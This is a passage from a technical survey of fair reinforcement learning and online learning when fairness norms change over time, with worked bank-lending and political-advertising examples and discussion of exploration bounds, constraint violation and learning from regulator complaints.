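The bound does not depend on how often the welfare function changes, or by how much. An adversary that changes the function at every step causes no more exploration than one that never changes it.

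However, the constants are enormous. With ten states, two actions, two groups, rewards between 0 and 1, $\gamma = 0.9$, $\lambda = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.5$ (5% of the largest possible value), the algorithm's formulas require about 570 million trials of each action in each state. A bank making 1,000 decisions a month would need about 950,000 years to complete them. Going from two groups to 200 would add only 2.4%. Cousins and colleagues note that a more careful analysis could lower the numbers. As it stands, the theorem shows what the amount of exploration depends on, but a bank can't use it to decide how long to experiment.

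### Learning the facts once

Suppose the system estimates every policy's value to every group to within $\eta$. Then, for any welfare function with steepness at most $\lambda$, its estimates give the welfare of every policy to within $\lambda\eta$, so the policy that looks best on the estimates is at most $2\lambda\eta$ worse than the best policy. This holds for all such welfare functions at once, including ones that nobody has thought of yet. The effects of each action on each group don't depend on the norm, so the system has to learn them only once. When the norm changes, it uses the same estimates to calculate a new policy.

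A small example shows the switch. A system has two options, and it knows that option a gives the two groups benefits of 1 and 0.2, while option b gives each of them 0.5. If it chooses a with probability $q$, the expected benefits are $0.5 + 0.5q$ and $0.5 - 0.3q$. The average is $0.5 + 0.1q$, which is largest at $q = 1$. The minimum is $0.5 - 0.3q$, which is largest at $q = 0$. The geometric mean is the square root of

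$$(0.5 + 0.5q)(0.5 - 0.3q) = 0.25 + 0.1q - 0.15q^2,$$

which is largest at $q = 1/3$.

| Norm | How often to choose a | Expected benefits | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average ($p = 1$) | Always | 1.00 and 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Geometric mean ($p = 0$) | One third of the time | 0.67 and 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Minimum ($p = -\infty$) | Never | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.50 |

The system can move from any row to any other without new data. Some norm changes don't require a new policy either, since always choosing $a$ is best for every $p$ above about 0.68.

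The middle row depends on applying the geometric mean to *expected* benefits, as Cousins and colleagues do. If one instead calculated the welfare of each actual outcome and then took the expectation, option *a* would score 0.45 and option *b* 0.50, so *b* would always be chosen. Fan, Tian and colleagues (2022) took that approach in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* and found that maximising the expected geometric mean of long-run totals is computationally intractable even with a small number of states. The choice of method matters most for one-off decisions, because over many rounds, a system that picks option *a* a third of the time will give the groups actual average benefits close to the expected 0.67 and 0.40 per round.

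An earlier result supports the same separation of facts from norms, and it does so in terms of regret. Wu, Braverman and Yang (2020), in *Accommodating Picky Customers*, let an adversary announce a new set of weights on $d$ objectives before each of $K$ episodes. Their comparator uses the best policy for each episode's weights, so this is dynamic regret, and for episodes of $H$ steps it grows only as

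$$\sqrt{\min(d,S)\, H^2 S A K}$$

up to logarithmic factors. As noted earlier, low dynamic regret is impossible in the worst case unless something limits how much the target moves. That applies to learners who find out the loss only after they decide. Here the target can move as far as it likes, because the learner knows where it is before acting and has only the fixed environment left to learn. Wu and colleagues also have a version that explores once, with no weights at all, and can then serve any weights announced later.

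But weights can express fewer norms than welfare functions. In the example, option a is best if group 1's weight is above 0.375, and option b is best if it is below. At exactly 0.375, every mixture of the two is equally good, so under no weights is choosing option a one third of the time the only best policy. Wu and colleagues' result extends to smooth nonlinear functions of each step's rewards, but not to functions of the groups' totals.

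### Which changes fall outside

**Data drift.** E4 never revises its estimates for a state it knows, and it observes no rewards while following its policies. Suppose option b deteriorates and now gives the groups 0.5 and 0.1. Under the minimum, the system should switch to a, which gives the worse-off group 0.2, but E4 would keep choosing b. *MetaCURL* (Marin Moreno, Brégère and colleagues, 2024) allows both the objective and the environment to change, so its guarantee covers norm change and data drift together. But the learner must already know how its actions affect the state, apart from random outside disturbances, and it sees each objective only after the episode.

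**Steep welfare functions.** The operator must fix $\lambda$ before learning starts, and doubling it multiplies the exploration bound by at least eight. No finite $\lambda$ works for power means with $0 \le p < 1$, which include the geometric mean ($p = 0$). If one group has a benefit of 1 and the other has nothing, raising the second group's benefit to 0.0001 raises the geometric mean from 0 to 0.01, a hundred times the change in benefit. The theorem therefore covers the geometric mean only if nobody's benefit can get close to zero. In the example, where benefits stay between 0.2 and 1, a $\lambda$ of 1.35 is enough. For simpler problems without changing states, *Revisiting Social Welfare in Bandits* (2025) gives near-optimal guarantees for the geometric mean and other power means under a fixed norm, and finds that stricter fairness criteria need more samples.

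A legal threshold is an extreme case of steepness. If a gap of 4.9 points complies and one of 5.1 points does not, welfare jumps at the threshold and no $\lambda$ is large enough. An operator could approximate demographic parity with a penalty, using

$$W(v) = \tfrac{1}{2}(v_A + v_B) - c\,|v_A - v_B|,$$

where $v_A$ and $v_B$ measure the groups' approval rates. This function is concave and has a steepness of at most $1 + 2c$. It discourages a gap without forbidding one.

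**Outcomes that nobody recorded.** A new norm must be a function of the group benefits that the system has been measuring. In the lending example, single parents gained protection after the bank had recorded outcomes only for A and B. The approval rates for A and B are compatible with almost any approval rate for single parents, so the bank cannot calculate the missing rate from them, and E4's guarantee has no earlier data to build on for the new group.

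The same can happen when every characteristic is recorded but the system has kept only separate totals for each. Suppose a lender approves all the women in group A and all the men in group B, but refuses all the men in A and all the women in B. If these four categories are equal in size, the totals show only that the lender approved half of each group and half of each sex. With $d$ yes-or-no characteristics, there are $2^d$ such combined groups. The algorithms in *Intersectional Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Large State and Constraint Spaces* (Eaton, Hussing and colleagues, 2025) can protect all of them without listing them one by one, but the fairness objective stays fixed, so the paper's results cover neither norm change nor data drift.

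E4's bound depends on the number of groups only through a logarithm, so an operator can record far more than the current norm needs without weakening the bound much. The bank could count repaid loans and defaults separately for each group. If a default later came to count as −1 instead of +1, as in the earlier example, the bank could still calculate the new norm from those counts. Individual fairness is harder to accommodate because it compares pairs of people, and group totals contain no information about pairs.

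**Many states.** Twenty yes-or-no facts about an applicant give more than a million states, and the exploration bound grows with the square of that number. Eaton and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that a standard algorithm can solve the ordinary one-reward problem at any size. *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (Bagatella, Rupf and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to E4's flexibility. Its method trains a neural network once on existing data to produce a family of policies, then searches the family when someone specifies an objective. The objective can be any differentiable function of how often the system takes each action in each state, and the method also runs in continuous state spaces. The paper proves that, with perfect training, the family contains a nearly optimal policy for every such objective, but not that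 the search will find it. The minimum isn't differentiable where two groups tie, so an operator with an egalitarian norm would have to use a smooth approximation, such as a power mean with a very low $p$.

### Unfairness while exploring

E4's guarantee limits how many exploratory actions the system takes, but it doesn't control who suffers from them. Cousins and colleagues acknowledge that exploration could harm some groups unfairly and say that operators should monitor and control for this.

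The worry is realistic. Baek (2021), in *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining*, showed that policies with the lowest possible regret put the burden of exploration on the most disadvantaged groups whenever possible. Baek proposes dividing the burden by a rule from bargaining theory, and tests this on dosing of the blood thinner warfarin for patients of different races and ages. *Collaborative Min-Max Regret in Grouped Multi-Armed Bandits* (2025) instead minimises the largest regret of any group. Both assume a fixed norm and population, and neither covers actions that change the state.

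Another option is to explore without breaking the current constraint. *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-free RL* (Huang, Yang and Liang, 2022) starts from a baseline policy known to satisfy a constraint with room to spare. The system deviates from this baseline only when its estimate of the constrained quantity, plus a margin for error, stays under the limit. With high probability it never breaks the constraint while exploring, and afterwards it can plan for any new objective and any new constraint without further data, provided that some policy satisfies the new constraint with room to spare. This covers norms that E4 cannot handle, such as a hard ceiling on the share of group B that a lender turns down. The environment must again stay fixed, and exploration is protected only against breaches of the old constraint, since the new one doesn't exist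 yet.

Huang and colleagues say that no learner can guarantee zero violations without such a baseline. Cousins and colleagues warn that comparing everything with an existing policy puts the status quo at the centre, along with any bias it contains. For a bank, the safe baseline would probably be its current lending rule.

One could also avoid exploration by learning only from records. *FairDICE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) presented the first method for optimising a nonlinear welfare function directly from a fixed dataset. *[Re] FairDICE* (Adema, Galliamov and colleagues, 2026) tried to replicate it and found a programming error. In the experiments with continuous environments, the code had given every recorded action the same weight, so it imitated past behaviour and ignored fairness. The corrected version learns fair policies that imitation cannot. But its results depend heavily on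 a setting that controls how closely it follows the records, and Adema and colleagues found no clear pattern for choosing it. Testing different values on real applicants would reintroduce exploration.

### Adapting a system already in use

Few deployed systems keep the kind of model that E4 builds. Siddique and colleagues, who criticised the need for complete retraining, leave the trained policy unchanged and add a second, smaller network that scores each action by its effect on welfare. The combined system raises the probability of high-scoring actions. They train the second network on records of the original policy, with some random actions mixed in, which they label using the welfare function. A new norm would need new labels and a new small network, but it could use the same records. The method requires that the system's single reward can be broken down by group, so it cannot help with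 a group that nobody recorded.

Its results are mixed. In a simulation of two endangered species, the adjusted policies produced the most equal populations of any method tested. In a harvesting game, adjusting one standard algorithm raised the worst-off crop's reward only from 0.01 to 0.03, whereas training that algorithm for fairness from the start gave 52. Siddique and colleagues aim to maximise the welfare of expected benefits, but their theorem concerns the expected welfare of actual outcomes. The two can favour different decisions, as the one-third policy showed.

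If new norms are likely to be power means, an operator can prepare for them by storing a few policies in advance. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, give an algorithm that builds a set containing, for every $p \le 1$, a policy that achieves at least a chosen fraction $\alpha$ of the best possible welfare. The size of the set is of the order of

$$\frac{\ln \kappa}{\ln(1/\alpha)},$$

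where $\kappa$ is the ratio of the largest possible reward to the smallest. It does not grow with the number of groups. In a public-health example, three policies were enough for $\alpha = 0.6$. In the two-option example, always choosing b achieves at least 83% of the best welfare for every power mean, so a single stored policy would do for an operator content with that. Unlike E4's theorem, this one includes the geometric mean, but only because it requires every reward to be above some positive minimum. An action that gives one group nothing breaks that condition, and for a lender, refusing a loan may be just such an action.

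## How closely can a system follow a definition revealed only after it decides?

E4 always has the current norm before it chooses a policy. A bank that learns what its regulator expects only from an audit of loans it has already made always has information that is at least one round out of date. How much this delay worsens its decisions depends on how the norm changes.

### A norm that changes at random

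Suppose the bank chooses each month between its two rules, approving exactly the repayers or approving 52% of each group. It finds out only afterwards whether equal opportunity or demographic parity applied, and using the wrong rule incurs a loss of 1. If a coin toss decides the norm every month, past norms don't help predict the next one, so any method of choosing is wrong half the time on average. Its expected loss over 1,000 months is therefore 500. A comparator that uses the right rule each month has no loss, so every algorithm's expected dynamic regret is also 500, or 0.5 per month.

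The same learner has low static regret. One norm usually comes up somewhat more often than the other, and the better fixed rule loses about 487 on average, so the learner's expected static regret is only about 13. For $T$ rounds it is roughly $\sqrt{T/2\pi}$. No learner can therefore guarantee static regret that grows more slowly than $\sqrt{T}$, a rate that recurs in the results below.

This argument holds no matter what changed. It would be just as impossible for a system to follow a population that flipped at random under a fixed norm.

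### Norms that switch rarely

If the norm switches $K$ times and the bank learns it exactly after each month, copying last month's norm gives the wrong one in only $K$ months. Real feedback is noisier. If each month's complaints indicate the right norm only 70% of the time, copying the latest signal selects the wrong norm in about 300 of 1,000 months, however rarely the norm switches.

The bank can do better by comparing whole sequences of rules. With at most one switch, there are 2,000 ways to use two rules over 1,000 months. Treat each sequence as an "expert", give it a weight that shrinks exponentially as its losses add up, and each month follow an expert drawn at random in proportion to the weights. This method, known as Hedge, keeps the learner's expected loss within

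$$\sqrt{\tfrac{T}{2}\ln M}$$

of the best of $M$ experts, provided that losses lie between 0 and 1 and the learner sees every expert's loss afterwards. For 2,000 experts and 1,000 months, that is 62. Measured by the complaints, a month on the wrong rule costs 0.4 more on average than a month on the right one (0.7 against 0.3). The bank therefore expects to use the wrong rule in at most 154 months, about half as many as by copying.

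More switches mean more sequences and a weaker bound:

| Switches allowed | Bound on extra loss over 1,000 months |
|---|---|
| 1 | 62 |
| 10 | 165 |
| 100 | 402 |

In general, with $N$ rules, the bound is of the order of $\sqrt{T(K+1)\ln(NT)}$. Researchers call this problem tracking the best expert. An algorithm called fixed share gets nearly the same bound without listing the sequences, by keeping one weight per rule. After each round it takes a small fraction of the total weight and divides it equally among the rules, so even a rule that has done badly for years keeps enough weight to recover quickly. Without that step, a rule that had lost 500 times under an old norm would need about 500 rounds under the new one to catch up.

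The guarantee covers norm change and data drift alike, since it makes no assumption about why the losses changed.

### Norms that move gradually

A norm like the one in the Gallup polls changes gradually, so there are no switches to count. Suppose the bank weights equal approval rates according to public support for them. Support rises by $\delta = 0.001$ a month, or a tenth of a percentage point, slightly faster than the Gallup trend. Each month the bank asks one randomly chosen person whether they support equal approval rates, and the yes-or-no answer has a standard deviation of up to $\sigma = 0.5$.

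If the bank averages the last $w$ answers, the average answer is about $w/2$ months old, so the estimate lags by about $\delta w/2$. It also has a random error of $\sigma/\sqrt{w}$. A longer window reduces the random error and increases the lag. The expected squared error is

$$\frac{\delta^2 w^2}{4} + \frac{\sigma^2}{w},$$

and setting its derivative to zero gives

$$w = \left(\frac{2\sigma^2}{\delta^2}\right)^{1/3} \approx 79 \text{ months}.$$

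At that window length, the lag is 4.0 percentage points and the random error 5.6, for a combined error of 6.9. The bank could improve on this only by getting better information. If it polled 1,000 people a month, the best window would shrink to 8 months and the combined error to 0.7 points.

With the best window, the error in each round is proportional to $\sigma^{2/3}\delta^{1/3}$. Over $T$ rounds the norm moves a total distance of $V = \delta T$, so if the loss is proportional to the error, the total loss is of the order of

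$$T \left(\frac{V}{T}\right)^{1/3} = V^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}.$$

No method can improve on this rate in the worst case. In a hard case, the norm stays at one of two levels for $w$ rounds, and then a coin toss picks the level for the next $w$. If the levels are about $\sigma/\sqrt{w}$ apart, $w$ noisy observations cannot reliably tell them apart, so the learner errs by about that much in a typical round. Choosing $w$ so that the jumps add up to $V$ again gives a total error of order $V^{1/3}T^{2/3}$.

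Noise accounts for much of the difficulty. When the learner sees the whole loss function after each round, the optimal dynamic regret is of the order of $\sqrt{T(1+P_T)}$, where $P_T$ is the path length of the comparator, according to *Regret and Cumulative Constraint Violation Analysis for Distributed Online Constrained Convex Optimization* (2021). Over 1,000 rounds, this expression is 34 for the bank's single switch from equal opportunity to demographic parity, which has a path length of 0.144, and 381 for a norm that switches every round. Both figures omit constants, so only the comparison between them is meaningful.

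The best window depends on $\delta$, which an operator rarely knows. That window also suits only gradual change. After an abrupt change in the law, an average over 79 months would take 40 months to get halfway to the new norm. The operator could discard old observations when it detects a change, but it would then have to tell a change from noise. It could also run several window lengths side by side and favour whichever has done best.

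### Fairness as a separate requirement

When fairness is a constraint separate from the loss, the learner chooses a rule $x_t$ in each round $t$ and only then sees a loss function $f_t$ and a fairness function $g_t$. A rule $x$ complies in that round if $g_t(x) \le 0$. The learner tries to keep both regret and constraint violation low.

The usual method adds a penalty to the loss and increases the penalty's weight, $\lambda$, after each violation. The learner minimises $f_t(x) + \lambda\, g_t(x)$, or takes a small step that reduces this sum, and then adds to $\lambda$ an amount proportional to $g_t(x_t)$.

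Suppose the norm becomes demographic parity with a tolerance of 5 points, and the bank's loss is the share of its decisions that misjudge repayment. Closing the 20-point gap takes 96 wrong decisions out of 1,000, so the bank does better by complying once $\lambda$ exceeds 0.096/0.20, or 0.48. The bank starts with $\lambda = 0$ and keeps its old rule, whose gap exceeds the tolerance by 0.15. After four months $\lambda$ has reached 0.60, and the bank closes the gap in the fifth month.

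The bank's next move depends on whether over-compliance earns credit. If it does, each month with no gap lowers $\lambda$ by 0.05, so after three such months $\lambda$ is back at 0.45 and the bank reopens the gap for a month. The violations and credits cancel, so the running total never exceeds 0.60, yet the bank breaks the norm by 15 points every fourth month indefinitely. If over-compliance earns no credit, the bank settles at a gap of exactly 5 points from the fifth month on.

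*Constrained Online Convex Optimization without Slater's Condition* (2026) treats the total in which slack in some rounds can cancel violations in others as the weaker measure, and modifies its algorithm to control the sum of the positive violations alone. Proofs in this field often use $\lambda$ to track violations. *Online Resource Allocation With General Constraints* (2026) uses the fact that every violation raises $\lambda$, so if $\lambda$ ends up small, the total violation must be small too. When an adversary picks the constraints, its algorithm still keeps violations to about $\sqrt{T}$, but guarantees only a fraction of the comparator's reward.

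In *Online Learning with Sample Path Constraints*, Mannor, Tsitsiklis and Yu (2009) proved that in general no learner can match a comparator that knows the whole future and earns the highest reward possible while meeting a constraint on average. This is a reason to settle for a weaker goal.

A small example shows the difficulty. A lender must keep its average gap within a limit over 1,000 rounds. In the first 500, a risky rule earns 1 per round but has a gap 1 point over the limit, while a cautious rule earns nothing and has a gap exactly at the limit. In the last 500, neither rule earns anything, and the risky rule's gap is either 1 point under the limit or over it again.

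In the first of these futures, the comparator uses the risky rule throughout, earns 500 and complies on average. In the second, it has to be cautious from the start. A lender that uses the risky rule in a share $q$ of the early rounds falls $500(1-q)$ short of the comparator's reward in the first future and goes $500q$ points over the limit in the second. The lender has to choose $q$ without knowing which future will occur, and for any $q$ at least one of these amounts is 250 or more.

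Mannor and colleagues also showed that a learner can reach a lowered version of the target, its convex hull, and that nothing higher is attainable when there is a single constraint. Later researchers restricted the comparator instead. In *Cautious regret minimization*, Liakopoulos, Destounis and colleagues (2019) compare the learner only with rules that stay within the budget over every window of $K$ rounds. This excludes a comparator that accumulates violations for 500 rounds and offsets them later. Most current work is stricter and requires the comparator to be one fixed rule that complies in every round.

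### The best current bounds

With that restriction, the results are strong and have improved quickly. In 2022, the best method that could keep regret to $\sqrt{T}$ without extra assumptions allowed violations of order $T^{3/4}$. By 2024, this had fallen to $\sqrt{T}\log T$. *Breaking the $O(\sqrt{T})$ Cumulative Constraint Violation Barrier* (Balasundaram, Mahendran and Vaze, 2026) reduced it to $T^{1/3}$ for rules with two adjustable numbers, such as the bank's two approval rates. The best bound on violations that holds for rules with any number of adjustable values is now $\sqrt{T}$.

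The algorithm takes a small step that reduces the latest loss, then moves to the nearest rule that satisfies every constraint revealed so far. Each new constraint can only cut the set of permitted rules down. If the learner has to move a distance $p$ to get back inside the set, and the cut is $w$ wide, the set has lost an area of at least $pw/2$ and a perimeter of at least

$$\sqrt{p^2 + w^2/4} - w/2.$$

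A narrow cut reduces the perimeter in proportion to $p$. For a wide cut, the product of the area lost and the perimeter lost is at least $p^3/4$. Because the original set has finite area and perimeter, total movement over $T$ rounds is at most of order $T^{1/3}$.

The theorem includes its constants, so it can be applied to the bank. For demographic parity and two approval rates between 0 and 1, the bound on total violation over $T$ rounds is $8T^{1/3}$, which is 80 over 1,000 months. That is an average of at most 8 percentage points a month, while a bank that ignored the norm would exceed the tolerance by 15. Over a million rounds, the bound on the average would fall to 0.08 points. An advertising platform makes a million decisions quickly, but a lender that revises its rule monthly will never reach a million rounds.

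For rules with many adjustable numbers, the algorithm can't do much better than $\sqrt{T}$. *Lower Bound on the Cumulative Constraint Violation for the OGD+Projection algorithm* (2026), by the same three authors, constructs a case in $d$ dimensions where the algorithm's violation is at least of order $T^{(d-1)/(2d)}$. This is $T^{1/4}$ for two dimensions and approaches $\sqrt{T}$ as $d$ grows.

Some results fit real norm changes better. An operator doesn't know how long the present norm will last, and *Optimal Anytime Algorithms for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints* (Sarkar and Sinha, 2025) gives an algorithm that doesn't need to know the total number of rounds in advance. Its bounds on regret and constraint violation are about $\sqrt{t}$ at every round $t$.

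Introducing a new definition gradually also helps. According to *Structure-Dependent Regret and Constraint Violation Bounds for Online Convex Optimization* (2026), if the constraint moves by at most $\delta_c$ per round, the total violation over $T$ rounds is of order $\sqrt{T\delta_c} + T\delta_c$. If a regulator tightens a limit by 15 percentage points in equal steps over the whole run, $T\delta_c$ is 0.15 however long the run is, so the total violation stays below a constant instead of growing with $T$.

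### When successive norms conflict

All these guarantees against a fixed comparator assume that at least one rule satisfies every norm in the sequence. Balasundaram and colleagues report that all earlier work on time-varying constraints made this assumption in some form. It is the approach's main weakness when norms change.

When the bank moves from equal opportunity to demographic parity, with 520 loans a month, a single rule can satisfy both definitions. The bank approves 87% of the repayers in each group and 69 defaulters in group B, which gives both groups an approval rate of 52%. This rule makes 139 wrong decisions a month. A bank that changed its rule when the definition changed would make no wrong decisions a month under equal opportunity and 96 under demographic parity. The standard theory compares the learner with the single rule, so a bank could use that rule forever and have no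 regret and no violation.

The projection algorithm would push the bank towards such a compromise, because it never drops a constraint. Once equal opportunity had applied for a single month, the bank would have to respect it permanently, even after the regulator had replaced it. This is reasonable if norms only tighten, as when an 80% threshold rises to full equality. If norms are replaced or relaxed, the system must still meet every earlier standard.

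Some norms cannot all be satisfied by one rule. Suppose a platform must first divide its political advertising equally among three parties, and later in proportion to their votes of 50%, 30% and 20%. No fixed division satisfies both norms, so there is no comparator. The theorems then provide no guarantee, and the projection algorithm has no permitted rule to move to.

The remedy is a comparator that can change every round and has to satisfy only the norm in force that round. *Doubly-Bounded Queue for Constrained Online Learning* (2024) bounds regret against a moving comparator when losses and constraints change, and the bound grows with the distance the comparator moves. That distance is unknown in advance, so the algorithm runs several copies of itself with step sizes that differ by factors of two, one of which is always close to the right size. Five copies are enough for 1,000 rounds.

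Even the best such learner violates the new norm to some extent after each unexpected change. When the norm changes to demographic parity without warning, a bank that was complying perfectly with equal opportunity violates the new norm by 20 points in the first month. No improvement in the algorithm can prevent this, although advance notice could.

### Fairness algorithms for changing environments

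Several algorithms apply these tools to fairness directly, and their titles refer to changing or dynamic environments. What changes in them is the data.

*Adaptive Fairness-Aware Online Meta-Learning for Changing Environments* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) introduced the first, FairSAOML, for a sequence of prediction tasks. It handles the unknown window length by running several learners at once, on intervals of 1, 2, 4, 8 tasks and so on. Each learner restarts when its interval ends, and the algorithm combines their outputs, giving more weight to learners that have done well. Because the lengths double, 96 tasks need only six learners. The algorithm enforces fairness through a penalty that grows after violations.

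Their measure of success is the worst static regret over any stretch of $\tau$ consecutive tasks. A learner cannot hide a bad period after a change behind a good record elsewhere. For every such stretch, the theorem bounds regret by an amount of order $\sqrt{\tau \log T}$ and fairness violation by

$$(\tau\, T \log T)^{1/4}.$$

The second bound is weak for short stretches. With 96 tasks and ignoring constants, it exceeds $\tau$ for stretches of seven tasks or fewer, so it allows a violation of one full unit in every task right after a change. Violations can also cancel out in the total, because the fairness function is the size of the gap minus a tolerance, and a task with no gap adds a negative value that offsets later violations.

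Zhao and colleagues used two datasets. The first records police stops in New York in 2009 and 2010. The algorithm predicts whether a pedestrian stopped on suspicion of carrying a weapon had one, and race is the protected characteristic. They split each borough's records into 32 tasks and presented three boroughs in succession, for example Brooklyn, Manhattan and Staten Island. The second dataset contains 100,000 film ratings, with gender as the protected characteristic. To simulate change, they used three copies of the ratings in succession and reversed the sign of every unprotected feature in the second copy.

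FairSAOML adapted to the changing environment better than the six alternatives, although it did not perform best at first. By the last several tasks, its ratios between the groups exceeded 0.8 on both demographic parity and equalised odds, which is stricter than equal opportunity because it also compares groups' false positive rates. FairSAOML was also more accurate than most of the alternatives.

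These results are about data drift. Moving from Brooklyn to Manhattan changes the population, and reversing the features changes how they relate to the outcome, but the fairness requirement stays the same. In the formal model, the loss function has a time index, while the fairness functions do not. The researchers could easily have tested norm change by switching, halfway through, the one setting that determines whether their formula expresses demographic parity or equal opportunity.

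In a longer version, *Dynamic Environment Responsive Online Meta-Learning with Fairness Awareness*, Zhao, Mi and colleagues (2024) tried other ways of choosing intervals, including one that does not require the number of tasks in advance. Their results on the film ratings show the window trade-off, since the versions with the longest intervals were slightly fairer in the first environment and less fair in the last. Each environment lasted 30 tasks and the longest intervals covered 32 or 64, so by the last environment they mixed data from different environments. The weights did not correct for this. In tests on the police data, the learners with long intervals kept gaining influence as more tasks arrived.

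*Towards Fair Disentangled Online Learning for Changing Environments* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) presents FairDolce, a method that is meant to avoid carrying over old data. One neural network separates each person's features into a part that keeps its meaning across environments and a part specific to the current one. A second network predicts from the first part only, subject to the fairness constraint. The paper's theorem gives a dynamic regret of order $\sqrt{T(1+P_T)}$ and a violation of order $\sqrt{T}$, counted without cancellation.

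Its published proof does not establish the regret bound. The proof sketch compares every step with the final round's comparator and gets a $\sqrt{T}$ bound with no path-length term. If that bound held for a moving comparator, it would contradict the coin-toss example. The stated bound may still be correct, since other algorithms achieve the same rate without fairness constraints.

The experiments used four datasets: police stops, crime in Chicago, German credit records, and images of handwritten digits. The digits appear at six angles. Their colour stands in for the protected characteristic, and its link to the correct label weakens from 0.9 to 0.05 as the angle changes. FairDolce was fairer and more accurate overall than FairSAOML and the other baselines. The task sequences were short, ranging from 6 tasks for German credit to 18 for the digits.

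FairDolce is poorly suited to norm change because its regret compares the second network with a single best version for the entire run. This assumes that a changing environment affects only how the system reads the data. But the algorithm enforces fairness in the second network, so if the norm changed from equal opportunity to demographic parity, that network would have to change even if every applicant stayed the same.

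### Learning to share political advertising

Zhou and colleagues come closer to the problem because they aim to handle fairness goals that evolve. They represent actions and fairness requirements as points in a graph. An arrow from an action to a requirement means the action affects that requirement, and an arrow from one action to another means taking the first also reveals what the second would have earned. In the advertising example, an action sells one unit of space to a party, and each requirement has a running count of one party's purchases. The reward is the platform's income minus a penalty for each party whose share is off target.

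The platform does not see the penalty formulas. It sees only the reward for its own choice and for those that the arrows reveal. The algorithm works as follows:

1. It keeps a weight for each action, which grows exponentially with the action's estimated rewards.
2. It chooses mostly in proportion to the weights, but mixes in some exploration, designed so that even the hardest action to observe has as good a chance as possible of being revealed.
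3. It divides each observed reward by the probability of observing it, so that actions it rarely sees do not look worse than they are.

The theorem bounds static regret. The bound is of order $\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithmic factors, if the platform sees every action's reward, and $\sqrt{|A|T}$ for $|A|$ actions if it sees only the reward of the action it took. For feedback between these extremes, the bound depends on the size of the largest set of actions whose arrows form no cycle. The paper describes a larger set as a sign of more informative feedback, but its own two extreme cases show the opposite. A bound on static regret does not help when the norm changes, as the 1,000-round example showed with the bank that never switched rules.

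The test had five parties and ran for between 30 and 80 rounds, with 30 trials at each length. Income came from real advertising data. In one arm, the platform saw only the reward for its own choice. In the second, it got extra feedback from a random graph that stayed fixed throughout each trial, and in the third, the graph changed every round. The platform did worst with no extra feedback, and slightly better with changing graphs than with fixed ones. Zhou and colleagues suggest that changing graphs may be more informative, which is plausible because an arrow missing from a fixed graph stays missing for the whole trial.

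The test kept the target shares fixed, and it was also too short to check the theorem. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, regret over 80 rounds cannot exceed 80, but with the paper's settings, one term of the full bound, $2\ln(5|A|/\delta)/\eta$, is already 207.

A deeper problem is that the penalty depends on everything the platform has sold so far. Ordinary regret measures how much better another action would have done in each round given the learner's actual history, so it doesn't account for what would have happened under a different history.

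Suppose there are two parties, each with a target of one half, and both pay the same. The platform sells every unit to party 1, so its penalty is 1 in every round (one half for each party) and 80 over 80 rounds. If it had sold only to party 1 before round $t$ and then to party 2 in that round, the penalty in round $t$ would have been lower by $2/t$. From round 2 onwards, these differences add up to an ordinary regret of about 8, even against a comparator that may change every round. Measured this way, shutting one party out completely looks like a small mistake, even though alternating between the parties from the start would have reduced the total penalty to about 3.

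The paper's two-round example evaluates the comparator on the history that the comparator's own decisions would create, but the proof evaluates each alternative on the learner's history. The proof therefore does not bound the regret in the example.

A running count would also make any change of norm partly retroactive. Suppose the platform gave each of three parties a third of its first 40 units, and the target then changed to 50%, 30% and 20%. To reach the new shares by round 80, the party now due 50% would need 27 of the remaining 40 units, or 67%, to make up for rounds in which the platform had followed the old norm. Restarting the count at the change would avoid this, but the platform would first have to know that the norm had changed.

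## Can a system learn an unstated definition from complaints?

The algorithms in the last section receive the whole fairness requirement after every round, as a function they can apply to any rule. Many regulators could not supply such a function. They can object that the bank treated two applicants too differently, but they can't specify how much difference is acceptable. Gillen, Jung and colleagues (2018), in *Online Learning with an Unknown Fairness Metric*, showed that a system can learn a norm from such objections alone, as long as the norm stays the same.

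### A regulator who flags pairs

The norm is individual fairness with an unknown measure of similarity $d$. In each round $k$ people arrive, each with $n$ recorded features, and the system gives person $i$ a probability $\pi_i$ of a favourable decision. The regulator then names every pair for which

$$|\pi_i - \pi_j| > d(x_i, x_j),$$

but does not say by how much the pair breaks the limit.

Suppose the same two kinds of applicant arrive every round and the distance between them is 0.4. The system starts with only the range 0 to 1 for this distance, so it first tries a gap of 0.5 between their chances. The regulator objects, so the distance is below 0.5. The system then tries 0.25 and the regulator doesn't object, so the distance is at least 0.25. Each round halves the range, and after seven rounds, three of them with complaints, the range is 0.398 to 0.406.

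The lack of complaints is informative here because the system treated the applicants as differently as its guess allowed. If it had guessed 0.25 but treated them almost alike for some other reason, it would have learned nothing about the guess from the lack of complaints.

Real applicants differ from round to round, so the system has to work out distances between people it has never compared. Gillen and colleagues assume that the measure has the form

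$$d(x,y) = \lVert A(x-y) \rVert$$

for some unknown matrix $A$, which weights the features and their combinations. The squared distance is then a linear function of the $n^2$ entries of $A^\top A$. Each informative answer rules out the matrices on one side of a plane, and a many-dimensional version of binary search narrows the set of matrices that remain.

The search is harder when the system must also earn a profit. To limit violations, it should guess near the middle of the set of remaining possibilities, so that every complaint removes a large part of the set. The standard way to limit regret is to act optimistically, on the most profitable possibility still open, but that possibility lies at the edge of the set, where a complaint may remove hardly anything. Gillen and colleagues use binary search for the fairness measure and optimism only for the unknown rewards. A wrong guess about a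 distance reduces profit only if it restricts the decision, and in that case the system learns something even if the regulator doesn't complain.

The number of pairs that the system treats more than $\varepsilon$ too differently is at most of the order of

$$k^2 n^2 \log(n/\varepsilon),$$

however long the system runs. With $\varepsilon$ of about $1/T$, the number of violations larger than that grows only with the logarithm of $T$, and regret is of the order of $k^2n^2\log T + n\sqrt{T}$, up to further logarithmic factors. The comparator knows both the measure and the rewards, and picks the best fair probabilities for each round's applicants.

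For batches of ten people with five features and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.05, the bound on violations is about 11,500 pairs, ignoring constants. A bank that split its 1,000 monthly applicants into such batches would compare 4,500 pairs a month. The bound is therefore equivalent to the regulator flagging every pair for about two and a half months, followed by no more violations of that size.

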